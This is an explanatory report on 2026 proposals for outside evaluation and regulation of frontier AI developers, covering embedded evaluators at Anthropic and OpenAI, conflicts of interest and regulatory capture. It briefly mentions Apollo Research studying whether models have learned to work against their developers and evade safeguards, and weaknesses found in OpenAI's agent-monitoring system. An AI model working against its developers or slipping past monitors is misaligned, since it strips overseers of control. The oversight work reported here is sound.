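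A test by a government agency might be quicker to introduce, but its usefulness would depend on how well the agency was staffed. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposal that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models, to test each frontier model before release. The centre could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The institute also warned about loosely worded duties to report incidents. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, officials still had not settled which incidents were serious enough to report.

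Embedded evaluators could learn much more about how a company behaves. Under Amodei's September 2026 proposal, outsiders with continuous access would check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a developer follows the practices it claims to (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). They might see, for example, that nobody had switched on the monitors for a set of tests.

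By mid-October Anthropic had given six METR researchers laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. METR will publish its own assessments, which Anthropic cannot block. Anthropic may ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data, but METR can tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. These terms are much freer than those OpenAI set for METR in 2025.

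On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether training has encouraged models to work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave out confidential information, but can't ask it to leave out a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

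The rule about employees is a serious limitation, because much of what outsiders know about how OpenAI treats warnings came from employees. Apollo is at least allowed to say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

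Even with limited access, outside evaluators can find problems that no customer would see. In a pilot review that summer, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, but agreed to publish only a broad summary (CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*).

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the inspectors that regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expected the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Permanent inspectors might also grow too comfortable with the company. FDA inspections predicted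 recalls only when the inspector was new to the plant, so replacing embedded evaluators from time to time would be sensible.

Embedded evaluators can also have conflicts of interest. The first one Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic is paying for the work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own framework, as The Decoder describes it, would require each developer to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to it, which would seem to rule out Accenture. The framework would also rate and assign evaluators so that companies couldn't pick the most lenient.

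### The proposals of 30 November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published an outline for a law on frontier AI, and a few hours later OpenAI published its essay on keeping people in control. Both wanted developers to prove that their safeguards were good enough before making models much more capable, but they disagreed about who should enforce this requirement.

| Question | Amodei's proposal | OpenAI's proposal |
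|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules? | Congress, with states free to be stricter | Developers, through shared standards |
| Who tests the models? | Government agencies or licensed outsiders | Not specified |
| When would limits apply? | When capabilities pass certain levels without matching safeguards | At successive levels of capability |
| What if a company doesn't comply? | The government could block training or use of a model | Not specified |

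Amodei's plan would also cover models that a company trains and uses internally, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). This would address METR's complaint that an assessment just before release comes too late. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days, so the company is asking for a law much stricter than its own rule. That is consistent with its argument that competition puts a company at a disadvantage if it alone is cautious, but Anthropic could still choose to wait longer than 14 days.

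OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist admitted the figures are hard to compare between companies, and that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's because they come from its internal code. Without an inspector, each company would measure its own models. The essay gives governments no specific role, although in 2023 OpenAI proposed an authority that could carry out inspections.

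### Capture, cost and voluntary promises

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry's biggest companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that the biggest companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but companies that make many small, customised models cannot (Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article).

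Exempting companies below a certain size would answer much of the objection about cost. If an annual audit costs $5 million, it would take 1% of a company's revenue at $500 million, the threshold in Anthropic's June framework, but half at $10 million. However, some safety researchers worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, and the exemption could leave these unaudited.

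Regulatory capture is harder to rule out. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes critics who think the companies are trying to set the terms of their own oversight while they court investors. Sarah Shoker, the former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of human extinction distracts from existing dangers, such as military uses of AI. A company can have selfish reasons for proposing a good rule, so such motives don't refute the case for inspections, but they are a reason for legislators to decide for themselves who may inspect, what counts as an adequate safeguard and what inspectors may publish.

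Governments can misuse these powers too. The US government gave Anthropic no specific details in the June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 away from its users, and the Future of Life Institute notes that similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. The government can therefore already stop a model within days, but it does so without anything like the public hearings over Three Mile Island. A board that had to publish its reasons and hear appeals would be slower, so it would need the power to stop a company temporarily in an emergency during the hearing.

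Companies could avoid most of these difficulties by regulating themselves, as they promised at the White House in 2023 and again in September 2026. But Wang and colleagues found that nobody had set up a way to monitor the 2023 promises. By July 2026, four leading developers had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Amodei welcomed the second agreement, but argued that one company breaking its word would be enough to endanger the public.

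Eleven weeks after his first essay on slowing down, Congress had passed no law on the subject. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, a law had become more likely because Democrats had won sweeping victories in the midterm elections and the public was increasingly worried about AI.
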